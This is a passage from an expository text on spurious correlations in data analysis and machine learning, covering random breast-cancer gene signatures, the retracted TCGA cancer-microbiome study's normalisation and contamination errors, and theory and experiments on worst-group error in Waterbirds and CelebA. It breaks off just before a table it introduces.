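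Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 Dutch patients. They began with three signatures that should have nothing to do with breast cancer, taken from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, skin cells from different places on the body, and the brains of mice after social defeat. For each signature, they combined the genes into the weighted sum that captured the most variation, split the patients at the median score and compared the survival of the two halves. All three predicted survival.

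They then collected 47 published breast cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. By the usual significance test, 42 of the 47 predicted survival. But 11 of the 47 did worse than the median random set, and only about 40% did better than 95% of the random sets. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors, including all 1,000 sets at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes.

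### One signal in many genes

If the genes had been unrelated to survival, about 5% of random sets would have passed a test at the 5% level. More passed because of proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and cell division affects the activity of thousands of genes.

To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues started with PCNA, a gene whose protein helps cells copy their DNA. In samples of 36 healthy tissues, they found the 131 genes whose activity followed PCNA's most closely, and used the median activity of these genes as an index. In the breast tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with this index.

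The researchers next used a straight-line fit to remove the part of each gene's activity that the index could predict. Most of the 47 signatures then lost nearly all their association with survival. When the researchers shuffled the index among patients before removing it, the associations remained, so the procedure itself had not damaged the data. Differences in how closely the signatures followed the index accounted for 90% of the variation in how strongly they predicted survival.

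Combining genes strengthens a weak signal that they share. Suppose each gene has a correlation of a with proliferation, and the rest of its variation is independent of the other genes. The average of k such genes then has this correlation with proliferation:

a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/k)

With a = 0.2, the correlation is 0.54 for ten genes and 0.90 for a hundred. Real genes can correlate positively or negatively with proliferation, but a weighted sum can account for this by giving some genes negative weights. Unlike in noise accumulation, adding random genes improves the prediction, because each one carries a little of the same signal.

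The correlation between a signature and survival is therefore real and would persist with any number of similar patients. It is incidental only in the sense that it doesn't show that the mechanism the signature is named after affects survival. Venet and colleagues compare this to people living longer in countries with more television sets per household. Wealth explains both, so the number of televisions could help predict life expectancy even though handing out televisions would not raise it. Similarly, a signature can be useful to doctors even if the biological explanation behind it is wrong.

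Some researchers tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues did this with a signature of embryonic stem cells, and the remaining genes still tracked the proliferation index much more closely than typical genes did. Because more than half of all genes carry the proliferation signal, deleting the known cell-division genes leaves much of it in the signature.

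### Objections and other groups of patients

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that this comparison overstated the success of random genes. A biological theory predicts which patients should do worse, but a random set counted as a success if it predicted survival in either direction. They estimate that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random successes, and that also specifying which genes should be more active and which less active would halve it again. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but even a quarter of 90% is several times what chance would produce.

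They also argued that a signature with a real biological basis should work in several independent groups of patients, while a random one that works in one group will fail in others. They then applied the mouse signature to patients whose tumours had high levels of the growth receptor HER2. The hazard ratio compares the death or relapse rates of the two groups into which the signature divides patients, with 1 meaning no difference. It was 2.4 in the Dutch data but only about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1 in the new analyses.

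This result is compatible with the proliferation explanation. Venet and colleagues had noted that proliferation predicts survival mostly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, and the new analyses covered a different mix of tumours. They had also repeated their main comparison in a second, mixed group of nearly 400 patients. The 47 signatures ranked almost identically there, and only about 30% of them beat the top 5% of random sets. A signature can predict survival in many groups of patients because proliferation does.

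Testing a signature in several groups of patients can still expose chance matches. Liu and colleagues used a computer search to find signatures that had hazard ratios above 20 in one group but were useless in others. They proposed a guideline that requires a signature to perform strongly in several groups and to be compared with 1,000 random signatures. Their own 17-gene signature ranked second, twelfth and second in three such comparisons, so a signature can pass this test.

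### Near-perfect predictions from microbes

In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types had a distinctive mix of microbes. They used 17,625 samples of tumours, normal tissue and blood from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection designed for studying human genes. Sequencing machines record DNA in short fragments called reads, and a read that matches no human DNA may come from a microbe in the sample. The researchers compared such reads with known microbial genomes and counted the matches for 1,993 genera, or groups of related species. About 60% of the entries in the resulting table of counts were zero.

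Most of the classifiers had an accuracy of 95–100%. Some distinguished one cancer type from all the others, and some distinguished tumours from normal tissue. For 20 cancer types, microbial DNA in the blood seemed to be enough, which raised hopes for a blood test.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model can detect a rare cancer. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, accounted for 79 of the 13,883 primary tumours, so a model that never predicted it would be right 99.4% of the time. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) found that only five of the 33 models trained to pick out one cancer type after the strictest removal of suspected contaminants were significantly more accurate than a model with no information.

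They also noticed that many of the most important microbes made no biological sense as predictors. The top feature for bladder cancer was a genus of bacteria found on seaweed. For colon cancer it was a virus that infects cereals, and for a cancer of the eye it was a bacterium that causes disease in coral.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two errors. The first was that many of the supposedly microbial reads were human. The Atlas had matched its reads to an incomplete version of the human genome, which left some human reads unmatched. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues compared the unmatched reads from 1,255 samples with a complete human genome and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million more human reads per sample, depending on the cancer type.

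Poore's team had passed these leftovers to Kraken, a program that assigns a read to a microbe if the two share an exact sequence of at least 31 DNA letters. Their database of 59,974 microbial genomes included many unfinished drafts, some of which contain fragments of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken could not identify human reads as human. It therefore counted human reads that matched the mislabelled fragments as bacterial.

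Gihawi and colleagues traced this in one bladder tumour. The original study had counted 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*, a common genus of bacteria, but they found only one when they used a database containing only finished bacterial genomes and the human genome. They then compared the tumour's 12 million leftover reads with every *Streptococcus* genome available in 2016, including drafts, and found 1.43 million matching pairs of reads. Of the matching reads, 98.1% also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the same database reduced the count to 10,792.

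The original counts were therefore a poor measure of which microbes the tumours contained, but this does not explain why the classifiers were so accurate. The blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023) points out that human DNA from different cancers is unlikely to differ enough to separate all the types. The leftover human DNA could help a classifier if its amount depended on where a sample was processed, which would be a batch effect. Batch effects are systematic differences between samples caused by how, where or when people collected and processed them.

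### How zeros became labels

The second error came from an attempt to remove batch effects. Before training their classifiers, Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, adjusting them to make samples from different places comparable. They did this in two steps, using tools designed for gene activity.

The first tool, Voom, puts counts on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Voom adds half a read to every count. In its standard form, the new value is

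log₂(1,000,000 × (count + 0.5) / (total reads + 1))

A microbe with no reads gets a value of 2.3 in a sample with 100,000 reads and −1 in a sample with a million. This matters little for genes, since most have some activity in every sample, but it makes the values for a microbe that is absent everywhere differ between samples.

The second tool estimates how each feature varies with technical conditions, such as the sequencing centre, and subtracts that variation. Even if a microbe is absent from every sample, the subtraction can shift its values by different amounts for different centres. The centres had sequenced different mixes of cancers, so a model could use these shifts to predict the type of cancer.

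Hepandensovirus, a virus of shrimp and other crustaceans, shows the effect.

| Samples | Raw count | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 79 adrenocortical carcinomas | 0 in all | 3.078874655 in 71 |
| 17,546 others | 0 in all but one, which had 2 | 3.078874655 or lower in at most 77 |

The virus's raw counts contain no information about adrenocortical carcinoma. After normalisation, a rule that flags every sample at or below 3.078874655 correctly flags 71 of the 79 cancers and wrongly flags at most 77 other samples. The virus became the most important feature in the model for this cancer, with an importance score nearly ten times that of the next microbe.

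Poore's team replied that the shift in the virus's values was only 0.006, too small to matter. A shift that small would not matter for a dense feature. If a gene's activity has a standard deviation of 1 in two equally large groups of patients, and the groups' averages differ by 0.006, the best threshold assigns 50.1% of patients to the right group. But the virus's raw values were almost all exactly zero, so natural variation did not obscure the small shift. Gihawi and colleagues note in their response that a learning algorithm can build a rule on a tiny difference. A decision tree, for instance, can place a threshold in a small gap between values.

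The training procedure may have made this worse. To balance the classes, it repeated samples from rare cancers until they were about as numerous as all the other samples combined. For adrenocortical carcinoma, it used up to 230 copies of each sample, so training strongly favored using any value that marked those samples.

It is still unclear exactly which step went wrong. Differences in the total number of reads cannot explain why 71 samples received an identical value. A simulation in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* shows one way batch correction can create a false signal. It generated 200 samples in four batches and gave each sample a fake disease label that had no effect on the data. Correction removed the batch effect and added no obvious pattern when the labels were unrelated to the batches, but when the fake disease was much more common in some batches than in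 others, the corrected samples clustered by disease.

In that simulation, the correction tool received the disease labels so it could preserve differences between diseases. Poore's team had instead given it the sample type, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood. The simulation therefore illustrates the danger of correcting for batches that overlap with the labels, but it does not reproduce what happened in the original study.

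### Classifiers trained on empty data

Gihawi and colleagues ran a more direct test that does not depend on knowing which step failed. They selected 170 genera that were present in fewer than 50 samples, then removed every sample that contained any of them. In the remaining 16,567 samples, every raw count for these genera was zero, so no classifier could have learned anything from those counts. The team then replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values. The strictest version of the original dataset included 66 of these genera, with values for 12,803 primary tumours.

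Using the original study's code, they trained a classifier for each of 32 cancer types. The median classifier detected 94% of the tumours of its type and rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen classifiers matched or exceeded the published models' AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. All of this performance must have come from the normalisation.

Cross-validation would not have revealed the problem. The team had normalised all the samples together, so the same false values marked the cancers in both the training and test sets. This resembles selection leakage, except that the leak occurred when the researchers computed the features. More samples processed the same way would not have helped either.

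### The original team's defence

The original team answered the criticism in detail in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They stressed that the cancer types were never an input to the normalisation. They also trained new classifiers on raw counts, separately for each of seven sequencing centres. These performed about as well as classifiers trained on the normalised counts and relied on many of the same microbes.

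They searched for human contamination and found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in the original database. Dropping all 145 affected genera made little difference to the classifiers. They attributed the critics' lower microbial counts mainly to a more complete human genome that was not available in 2020. When they applied the critics' counting method to the whole Atlas, they still found differences between cancer types.

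Some of these arguments are weak. A low share of contaminated genomes does not imply a low share of false reads, because one mislabelled fragment can cause every human read that matches it to be counted as microbial. The human reference genome has improved since 2020, which helps to explain why the team missed so many human reads then, but those reads were still human.

Normalisation cannot explain the results from raw counts within single centres, so something in those counts did differ between cancer types. The difference might still have been a batch effect, because each centre received tumours from many hospitals, and hospitals tended to supply particular cancers. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, predicted cancer type within each centre using only a label for where the tissue came from, with a median AUROC of 0.92. A classifier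 could therefore do very well by recognising contamination specific to each hospital, even if the tumours contained no microbes.

*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* tried to remove such effects from the original raw counts. It subtracted microbial patterns that also appeared in patients' normal tissue, then adjusted for differences between hospitals. A classifier trained on the result picked the correct cancer type out of 16 only 6% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common type. But the correction may also have removed real differences between cancers. If one hospital supplies nearly all the samples of a cancer, no adjustment can reliably separate the hospital's effect from the cancer's.

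### The evidence since the retraction

*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times, Retraction Watch reported, and it had been key to founding a biotech company. More than a dozen later studies had reused its data.

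Better evidence came from a 2025 study by Gihawi and colleagues of 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer. The data were collected separately by Genomics England, a national sequencing programme, and had much weaker batch effects. The classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.85, but when the median classifier predicted a cancer type, it was right only 18% of the time. This can happen when a cancer is uncommon among the patients. If it accounts for 5% of them, and a classifier detects 67% of its cases while wrongly flagging 15% of everyone else, only 19% of its positive predictions will be right.

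Colorectal cancer was the only cancer whose classifier did significantly better than always predicting no, and 95% of that classifier's positive predictions were right. This result is biologically plausible because the bowel is full of bacteria, and colorectal tumours also had distinctive microbes in two other datasets. Oral cancers had some distinctive microbes too, but only 45% of the positive predictions for them were right.

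A Johns Hopkins team recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from the Atlas and still found well-known cancer microbes, such as human papillomavirus (HPV) and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. According to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*, the retracted study's counts were at least 56 times as high as the team's in about half of the comparisons. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* reports that, in oral tumours, the retracted method's results were almost uncorrelated with direct measurements from bacterial sequencing (−0.03), while another method's results had a correlation of 0.73.

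Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, compared the Johns Hopkins table of counts with a newer one from the original team. Both were even sparser than the first table, with 85% and 94% of their entries equal to zero. For 19 or 20 of the 24 cancer types, depending on which table the comparison started from, a cancer's microbes in one table were more similar to the same cancer's microbes in the other table than to those of other cancers.

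Ma and colleagues conclude that cancer types do have reproducible microbial signatures. However, both tables describe mostly the same tumours from the same hospitals, and the analysis did not adjust for batch effects. Agreement between the tables suggests that the signatures do not come from one team's software, but contamination from a hospital would appear in both.

Links between microbes and survival were much less reliable. The two tables produced 85 significant links, but only four appeared in both. Shuffling the patients produced about as many links, so chance alone could explain the total. Here the spurious links do seem to result from searching many features.

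Researchers still disagree about how much microbial DNA most tumours contain and whether it differs by cancer type. A 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, calls the question unresolved for tissues with few microbes. Another, *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, concludes that bacteria probably exist in tumours, but perhaps at much lower levels than early studies reported. Little evidence outside the Atlas supports the claim that nearly every cancer type has a microbial signature strong enough for diagnosis.

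### Which checks work

No single check would have caught all of these problems. The table shows which ones each check could be expected to reveal.

| Check | Shared proliferation signal | Values created by normalisation | Contamination specific to a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back samples from the same dataset | No | No | No |
| Shuffled labels | No | No | No |
| Random sets of features | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
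| Features known to be empty | No | Yes | No |
| Samples from other hospitals | No | Yes, if normalised separately | Yes |

Shuffling labels is a good test for chance correlations, but these correlations were not due to chance. When Sepich-Poore and colleagues shuffled the cancer types as a control, their classifiers' performance fell, as it should. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to a false marker as well as to real biology, so performance would fall in either case.

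Comparing the chosen features with random sets tests whether the chosen ones are special. This test suits gene signatures because the claim is about particular genes. If random microbes predicted cancer type as well as the selected ones, that would also be suspicious, but the result would not show whether the cause was normalisation, contamination or a widespread biological difference.

A test on empty features needs no new patients, and it applies to any sparse data that researchers transform before training. However, it only detects signals created after the counting. It would miss contamination from a hospital, which is already present in the raw counts, because the features for those microbes would not be empty.

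When a classifier is tested on another hospital's samples, the normalisation must exclude those samples, or false markers could carry over to them. Each cancer must also come from at least two hospitals, so that the classifier can be trained on it at one and tested on it at another. A proliferation signature would still pass this test, because fast-growing tumours are dangerous at every hospital.

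## Bird photographs and misleading backgrounds

In the cancer data, researchers could not fully separate biology from hospital contamination. Photographs allow a cleaner experiment because an experimenter can cut out a bird and paste it onto any background. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used such pictures in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* to test whether extra features make a model rely more on the background. A model is overparameterised if it has enough adjustable weights to fit every training example exactly.

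### Two datasets with known exceptions

The Waterbirds dataset is used to train models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The dataset's makers counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, then pasted each bird onto a forest, an ocean or a lake. Most of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and most of the landbirds are on land, so the background is strongly but incidentally correlated with the label. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training photographs, according to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025).

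CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature because the dataset contains few blond men.

The label and the spurious feature together divide each dataset into four groups. Worst-group error is the highest error rate among these groups. A model that recognised only backgrounds would have a low average error on Waterbirds but a worst-group error of 100%.

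Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 photographs contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues therefore mostly used a reweighted objective, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups contribute equally. If a group makes up 1% of the data, for instance, the loss on each of its examples is multiplied by 100. Reweighting requires knowing the background of every training photograph.

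### Larger models and the exceptions

For CelebA, the researchers trained a small image network and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a pretrained network to extract features from each photograph, then computed up to 10,000 new features from those. Each new feature was a random weighted sum of the extracted features, with negative values set to zero. A linear classifier then learned a weight for each new feature.

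| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Size with the lowest worst-group test error | Width 1 | 90 features |
| Worst-group training error at that size | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Worst-group test error at that size | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, average test error fell as the models got larger, a pattern related to double descent. The large models fitted every blond man and every waterbird on land in the training set, but often failed on new ones because they had memorised these exceptions without learning a rule that covered them.

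These results are for the reweighted objective. With ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size, while the best average errors were 4.6% and 4.2%. The extra features therefore removed the benefit of reweighting, but small models also relied on the spurious feature under ordinary training.

Later work also found that size does little harm in ordinary training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of several kinds of network and never found that larger ones did worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger networks did better if they had been pretrained on other photographs but not if they were trained from scratch, so the benefit seems to depend on what the larger networks learn in pretraining.

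Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data to test when larger models do worse under reweighting. They generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy readings of the label and 100 clearer readings of a spurious attribute that matched the label 90% of the time. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious readings with noise centred on zero, and also when the four groups were equal in size. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when few examples had an attribute that didn't match the label and the spurious readings were clear enough compared with the readings of the label.

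### Memorising one example at a time

To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. The label and the background are each +1 or −1. The core feature is the label plus noise with variance σ²_core, and the spurious feature is the background plus noise with variance σ²_spu. Each noise feature has variance σ²_noise/N, so the vector of an example's noise features has a squared length of about σ²_noise however large N is.

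Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. With 10,000 noise features, the cosine of the angle between two examples' noise vectors is typically around 0.01. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the model's weights therefore changes that example's score and hardly affects any other. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, a linear model can correct its score for each example separately in this way. This is memorisation, because the corrections don't improve its predictions on new photographs.

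Many different sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Logistic regression trained for long enough by gradient descent approaches the set with the smallest sum of squares among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Memorisation adds to that sum, so this smallest-norm solution keeps memorisation to a minimum.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are exceptions, and the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular with length 1. The background feature has no noise, and the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 1 on the background gives each of the 950 ordinary photographs the required score of 1. Each exception gets −1, so it needs a weight of 2 on its noise vector to reach 1, which adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squared weights. With 50 exceptions, the total is about 200.

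Because the core feature is noisy, a model that uses only that feature has to memorise part of the answer for many photographs in all four groups. Its sum of squares is at least 460, so a model that uses the background has a smaller sum. With 200 exceptions, using the background would bring the sum to at least 640, and the model that uses the core feature would have the smaller sum.

### What the theorem requires

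Sagawa and colleagues proved that with enough noise features, the smallest-norm solution has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing. The proof also covers models that combine the core and spurious features. It has these conditions, where n_maj is the number of training examples whose background matches their label:

- At most one training example in 2,001 is an exception, and there are at least 100 exceptions.
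- The core feature is noisy, with σ²_core ≥ 1.
- The spurious feature is very clear, with σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 ln(100 n_maj)).
- The noise vectors are not too long, with σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600².

With no noise features, reweighted training has a worst-group error under 1/4 as the dataset grows. This part of the theorem assumes that σ²_core = 1, that the spurious feature has no noise, and that exactly 1 in every 2,001 examples is an exception.

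The theorem's conditions are extreme. They require at least 200,100 training examples, while Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000. With 200,100 examples, the spurious feature's noise can have a standard deviation of at most 0.06, compared with at least 1 for the core feature. The theorem proves that extra features can ruin a reweighted model, but the simulations with 10% exceptions are better evidence that this happens under ordinary conditions.

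### Why discarding photographs works

Reweighting stops working once a model can fit every training example. The smallest-norm solution must give every example a score of at least 1, even if an example is counted 100 times, so reweighted and ordinary training approach the same solution. The Waterbirds results are consistent with this. The lowest worst-group error of an overparameterised model was 42.4% with reweighting, close to the 44% with ordinary training.

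Subsampling randomly removes examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. In the example with 1,000 photographs, this leaves 50 exceptions and 50 ordinary ones. The background now matches the label only half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. Memorising all 100 photographs without the background gives a norm penalty of 100, while using the core feature gives about 46. The smallest-norm solution therefore uses the core feature.

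On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large model trained on that fraction had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. On subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors. But the improved accuracy on blond men came with a much higher average error on CelebA, 11.1% compared with 4.6% for the best ordinary model. Like reweighting, subsampling also requires group labels.

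### Measuring reliance on the background

Both remedies need labels for the spurious features, which most datasets lack. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses ordinary training, mainly for ridge regression. Each input has a core part x, such as a boat, and a spurious part s, such as the blue water behind it. The label g depends only on x, but s correlates with x.

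To measure how much a model f relies on s, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, x̃, and leave the background alone. They define

C = Cov(f(x̃, s), g)

where g is still the label of the original input. In the boat example, a truck now stands in front of the blue water. If the model still tends to predict "boat", it must be using the water, and C is positive. If it ignores the background, C is zero.

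C is zero on average when there are more training examples than features and no penalty, because the true weights on the background are zero and unpenalised regression estimates them without bias. Adding a ridge penalty raises C at first, but a strong enough penalty shrinks all the model's predictions towards zero, so C falls again.

C also depends on how simple the spurious feature is. Bombari and Mondelli call a background simple if its pixels vary together, so that a few directions account for most of its variance. Blue water is simple because one number for its shade describes much of it. To test the effect of simplicity, they whitened the backgrounds of 10,000 small pictures of boats and trucks to various degrees, which spreads the variance more evenly over all directions. C fell as they whitened the backgrounds more.

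The ordinary test error rose at the same time, because boats in the test set also tend to be on water. Bombari and Mondelli proved that this trade-off holds generally when there are enough examples per feature and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances. Under these conditions, the penalty that minimises ordinary test error is always in the range where C is positive and still rising. An analyst who chooses the penalty by cross-validation will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background.

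### An example with two features

The case of one core and one spurious feature can be worked out by hand. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of α, and the label is the core feature plus noise. Let τ be the effective penalty, which is close to the ridge penalty λ when data are plentiful and larger when they are scarce. The ridge weights are then

core weight = (1 + τ − α²) / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

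spurious weight = ατ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

After the core feature has been replaced, only the spurious feature still connects the prediction to the original label, and its covariance with that label is α. Multiplying the spurious weight by α gives

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

The table shows the results for α = 0.9.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
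|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

C is highest when τ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.44 here. A weaker correlation gives a much lower peak. For α = 0.5, the maximum of C is 0.07.

The fall in C beyond the peak is misleading if the model is a classifier. A classifier uses only the sign of its score, so shrinking both weights by the same factor doesn't change its predictions. Its predictions depend on the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight, which keeps rising towards α as the penalty increases.

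The same example shows the effect of simplicity. Tripling the spurious feature's scale while keeping its correlation the same raises C at τ = 0.44 from 0.28 to 0.51. A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so the penalty on it is lower.

### A penalty that nobody set

Bombari and Mondelli also trained overparameterised two-layer networks and found that C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they studied a model that, like the Waterbirds classifier, learns weights on a large number of random features. Each feature is a random weighted sum of the inputs passed through a nonlinear function. If there are many more random features than examples, the model makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original inputs with the penalty

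(2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) × (λ/μ₁²)

Here 2d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples and p is the number of random features, while μ₁² and μ̃² measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function. The first term remains even if λ is zero, and it does not shrink as p grows. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and the common nonlinear function tanh, the first term is about 0.05, which is enough to make C clearly positive. With a more nearly linear function, it is about 0.005 and C is close to zero.

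The noise features in the model by Sagawa and colleagues also act as a hidden penalty. Suppose a model has to match every label exactly and each example has its own noise vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. If the core and spurious features leave an error of e on an example, the noise vector has to make up the difference, which adds e² to the sum of squared weights. The smallest-norm solution therefore minimises the squared weights on the core and spurious features plus the sum of these squared errors, which is ridge regression with λ = 1.

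### Whether a stronger penalty helps

The two papers' findings on penalties seem to conflict. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong L2 penalty reduced the worst-group error of large models, while Bombari and Mondelli show that a ridge penalty can make a model rely on a feature it would not otherwise use.

Much of the difference comes from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues saw the improvement in reweighted models. A strong penalty stops the model from fitting every example, so some errors on the exceptions remain, and reweighting gives those errors more weight in the loss. In ordinary training, a strong penalty left worst-group error about the same or made it worse, which agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's findings.

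Reweighting can do better than it did in the first experiments when it is well tuned. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 87.6% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA for reweighting. Group DRO, which focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Both methods used group labels for training and for choosing settings.

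A penalty of zero also means different things in the two papers. Bombari and Mondelli's result that C is zero at λ = 0 requires more examples than features. In an overparameterised model, the hidden penalty remains even when λ is zero.

The papers also make different assumptions about the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli assume that the background adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the core feature is a noisy measure of the label, so the background does add information, and even an ideal model with unlimited data would use it to lower its average error.

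Suppose the core feature's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the background matches the label in 95% of examples. The model with the lowest average error misclassifies only 4% of all examples, but 68% of those whose background doesn't match the label. A model that uses only the core feature misclassifies 16% of both groups. No penalty on the weights can resolve this conflict between average error and error on the mismatched examples, because ordinary training minimizes average error.

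Removing the penalty altogether can make a model rely on chance correlations. Unpenalised regression gives each direction in the data a weight equal to its covariance with the label divided by its variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that a tiny chance covariance can therefore give a very large weight to a direction that hardly varies. Ridge prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. This protects against chance correlations in directions with little variance, but it can increase reliance on an incidental correlation in a direction with high variance.

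### Removing the advantage of simple features

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest-norm classifier and the L2-penalised one both have this bias toward high-variance directions. If a direction has variance v, changing the typical score by b along it adds b²/v to the sum of squared weights. A background feature on five times the scale of the core feature therefore adds only 1/25 as much for the same change in score. Whitening all the features first removes this advantage by giving every direction the same variance. Unlike reweighting, it requires no group labels.

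They tested whitening on the model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features, using 1,000 examples with 10% exceptions. The core and spurious features were equally precise, but the spurious one had five times the scale. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and still did much better than ordinary training when there were more.

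On Waterbirds, whitening the final features of a trained network raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Whitening did not change the information in the features, so the original errors came partly from how the classifier combined them. *HSFM* (2026) makes the same point about spurious correlations in general.

Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that such words may not be simple in the relevant sense, and that a model may need them to judge the pair. Whitening helps only if the misleading feature is the one with high variance. It can also inflate directions that hardly vary, so Holstege and colleagues used a variance estimate that corrects for this.

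### How a shortcut can block the real rule

A network can favour a shortcut without memorising examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network that gets new examples at every training step, so it has no repeated examples to memorise. Each example has d inputs of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (the XOR rule), and the third input matches the label in all but a small share q of examples.

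The network can use the third input directly but has to combine the first two, so the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially from the start, while the weights for the real rule start much further behind. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, it learns little more from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if q is small enough compared with 1/ln d, accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

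When exceptions were more common, the simulated network eventually learned the rule, with some neurons switching to it while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the real rule grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. This rate is 0.40 when q is 10%, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%, so the network needs roughly 30 times as long at 0.1% as at 10%.

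The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect how much a network relies on spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates reduced this reliance in many datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Their explanation is that large steps quickly make the network very confident, even when it is wrong about images that don't fit the spurious pattern.

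If m is the score for the correct label, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose 2.5% of examples are exceptions and the network relies entirely on the shortcut. With scores of 1 for ordinary examples and −1 for exceptions, the exceptions account for 10% of the total loss. With scores of 5 and −5, they account for 95%. High confidence therefore has much the same effect as giving the exceptions more weight, without requiring anyone to label them. The network could still reduce this loss by memorising the exceptions, which Barsbey and colleagues think is more likely at low learning rates.

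In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report a case where a stronger spurious correlation made the real rule easier to learn. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The table shows the share of 30 training runs in which the model at some point classified every test exception correctly.

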